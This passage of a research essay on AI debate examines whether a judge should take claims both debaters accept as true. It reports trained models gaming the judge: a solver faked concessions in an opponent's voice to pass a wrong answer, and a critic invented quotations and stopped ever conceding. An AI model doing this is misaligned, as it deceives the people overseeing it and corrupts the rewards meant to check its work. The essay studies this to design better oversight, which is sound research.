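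The opponent never saw the altered argument, and its rebuttal still addressed the original, so a fallacy introduced by the alteration went unanswered. Under the shared-premises rule, a judge who took silence for acceptance would have treated that fallacy as a premise both debaters accepted.

Speaking order affected verdicts more than the rewriting did. Judges named the real culprit 63 percent of the time when the side accusing that person spoke first, and 41 percent when it spoke second. The 88 judges who correctly identified which side had been rewritten chose that side 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the other judges.

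Of the people who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the others. Neither debater could deny the physical facts of the story, so this is weak evidence that judges do better when they start from what both sides must accept. But people chose what to focus on, and the more careful readers may have chosen the physical evidence.

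### After training against the judge

All these debaters were models following instructions, whereas training gives debaters an incentive to find out what the judge will believe. In the mathematics experiments of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), a Gemini 2.5 Flash model had this incentive as both solver and critic.

When trained without a critic, the solver began faking agreement by writing comments in the voice of the judge or an imaginary opponent. About 90 percent of its solutions did this by 30 percent of the way through training. In one problem, a secretary has nine letters to type in a day, always takes the top one from a pile, and has typed letter 8 by lunch. The question is how many typing orders remain possible for the afternoon. The solver answered 128 and added remarks from the absent opponent, including "Bob can't find flaws," and the real judge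 approved. The correct answer is 704. The solver had counted the 128 possible sets of earlier letters still in the pile but ignored that letter 9 might already be typed or might arrive at various points in the afternoon.

A judge who treats agreement as evidence can be misled by a debater who writes false concessions on the opponent's behalf. To prevent this, the software running the debate would have to record each side's concessions itself.

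The critic's prompt told it to confirm a correct solution, and early in training it often did. But the critic got no reward from votes for the solver, so conceding could only lower its reward, and by late in training it almost always objected. The judge therefore can't learn much from the critic's refusal to agree. It can learn a little more from which steps the critic leaves unchallenged, but not a lot, because the critic had a tight word limit and its prompt asked for one decisive error.

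One transcript comes close to the procedure the rule envisages. The task was to minimise the product of two sums that together make 8, where each sum adds three ratios between the same three positive numbers. The solver worked out that one of the sums can't be lower than about 3.62 and assumed it could reach that value. The critic objected to this assumption alone. The judge found that a sum at that limit would need three equal ratios, and since the ratios multiply to 1, each would be 1 and the sum would be 3. The critic was right. The judge then spent a long time looking for the true minimum, failed to find it, and ruled against the solver on the disputed step. (The solver's answer was about 15.86, and the minimum is about 15.97.)

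The instructions asked the judge to decide whether the final answer was right, which is harder than checking the disputed step because a flawed argument can still reach a right answer. The researchers point out that a judge who spots a flaw may then have to solve the problem itself, so debate saves it less work than intended. A judge who relies only on shared premises would stop at the flaw. It would sometimes reject a right answer reached by bad reasoning, which seems acceptable if the aim is to reward sound arguments.

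When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting its answer to fewer than fifty words, the critic learned to invent quotations from the solution. The judge often believed them, even though it had the solution in front of it. Letting the solver reply improved the verdicts, and the solver became nearly as accurate as one trained with the stronger judge and no reply. The reply helped a judge that couldn't check much for itself, whereas further speeches had not helped the untrained pairs. Software like that used in the story debates could have caught the invented quotations without the solver's help.

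A critic that can tell correct solutions from incorrect ones may still fail to persuade a judge. In a side experiment, the researchers trained a critic with rewards based on known answers. It learned to classify solutions well, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on persuading the judge to reach the correct verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were too erratic or too hard to change.

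### Premises fixed in advance

In these mathematics debates, the judge's rule for accepting premises didn't depend on whether the debaters agreed on them. Its prompt allowed solutions to use standard definitions and well-known facts from a typical undergraduate mathematics degree without proof. If a solution relied on an advanced theorem, a competition solution, a paper or a blog post without proving the result in full, the judge was to mark it incorrect. The prompt let the judge decide which results were standard and which were advanced, and warned that the solver might cite results that don't exist.

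| Claim in the argument | Judge with a fixed list | Judge who relies on shared premises |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fact, critic says nothing | Accepts | Accepts |
| Genuine advanced theorem, critic accepts it | Rejects without a proof | Accepts |
| Invented theorem, critic misses it | Rejects without a proof | Accepts |
| Standard fact, critic disputes it | Accepts | Rules on the dispute |

A fixed list protects the judge when both debaters share a false belief, unless the belief is a standard one. It also resists forged concessions. But the debaters can assume only what someone already knew to put on the list. An honest solver who uses an advanced theorem must prove it, and some proofs would be too long for a weak judge to follow. A list of undergraduate physics facts doesn't help the boss who has never heard of energy, because the boss can't tell what belongs on it.

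The judge's prompt contained this rule with or without a critic, and the solver still learned to mislead the judge when there was no critic. The researchers didn't test the rule separately. It seems worth trying a combined rule under which the judge accepts a claim if both debaters do, but requires a proof or a checkable source for any named theorem, statistic or quotation.

### A direct test

The studies above suggest testing the shared-premises rule by keeping the debates the same and changing only how the judge uses claims both debaters accept.

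1. Choose problems in which a computer can check every intermediate claim, such as long calculations or the step-by-step execution of a program. The researchers then know whether each agreed premise is true, as well as the final answer.
2. Have two strong models argue under the OpenAI rules, with recursion down to one disputed claim. Software records what each side has accepted, and nothing counts as accepted unless the opponent had a turn in which to challenge it.
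3. Show the same debates to judges with different instructions. Some weigh every claim on its merits, some take accepted claims as true and rule only on the disputed one, and some admit only a fixed list of facts.
4. In half the debates, make the critic's last objection false but similar in length and tone to a true one. A judge who always sides with the critic will be right half the time.
5. In some debates, have both debaters accept a false premise, and vary how often this happens.

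The answer key needs to be checked as carefully as the debates. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* followed earlier experiments by the same researchers on BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark. In those experiments, debate appeared to make judges approve 90 percent of wrong solutions, compared with 30 percent when they saw only the solution. The researchers traced much of this to faulty tests and ambiguous instructions, and an automated review flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks. One task asked for a series running from one date to another, with both dates included. For 1 to 10 January, both debaters produced ten entries and the judge approved, but the test required nine. An experiment that used this test as its answer key would have recorded the debaters' shared premise as false, although it was true.

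The most useful figure would be how often a judge is right when it rejects a claim both debaters accept, because the instructions lead to different verdicts only in those cases. The gpt-oss counts give a rough lower bound on this figure for whole solutions, but no published study gives it for premises. The judge's accuracy on the disputed claim when the critic is wrong would show whether it checks the claim or copies the critic. The experiment would need about 1,250 verdicts under each instruction to have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement from 70 to 75 percent, or fewer if it compares judges on the same debates.

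The test should include both human and model judges, and it should cover judges who lack facts, judges who lack concepts and judges who lack computing power, because a rule that works for the first group may fail for the others. Researchers would then need to repeat it with debaters trained against each kind of judge, because debaters who know that a judge accepts whatever goes unchallenged will change what they concede. The trained critic in the mathematics debates had almost stopped conceding anything.
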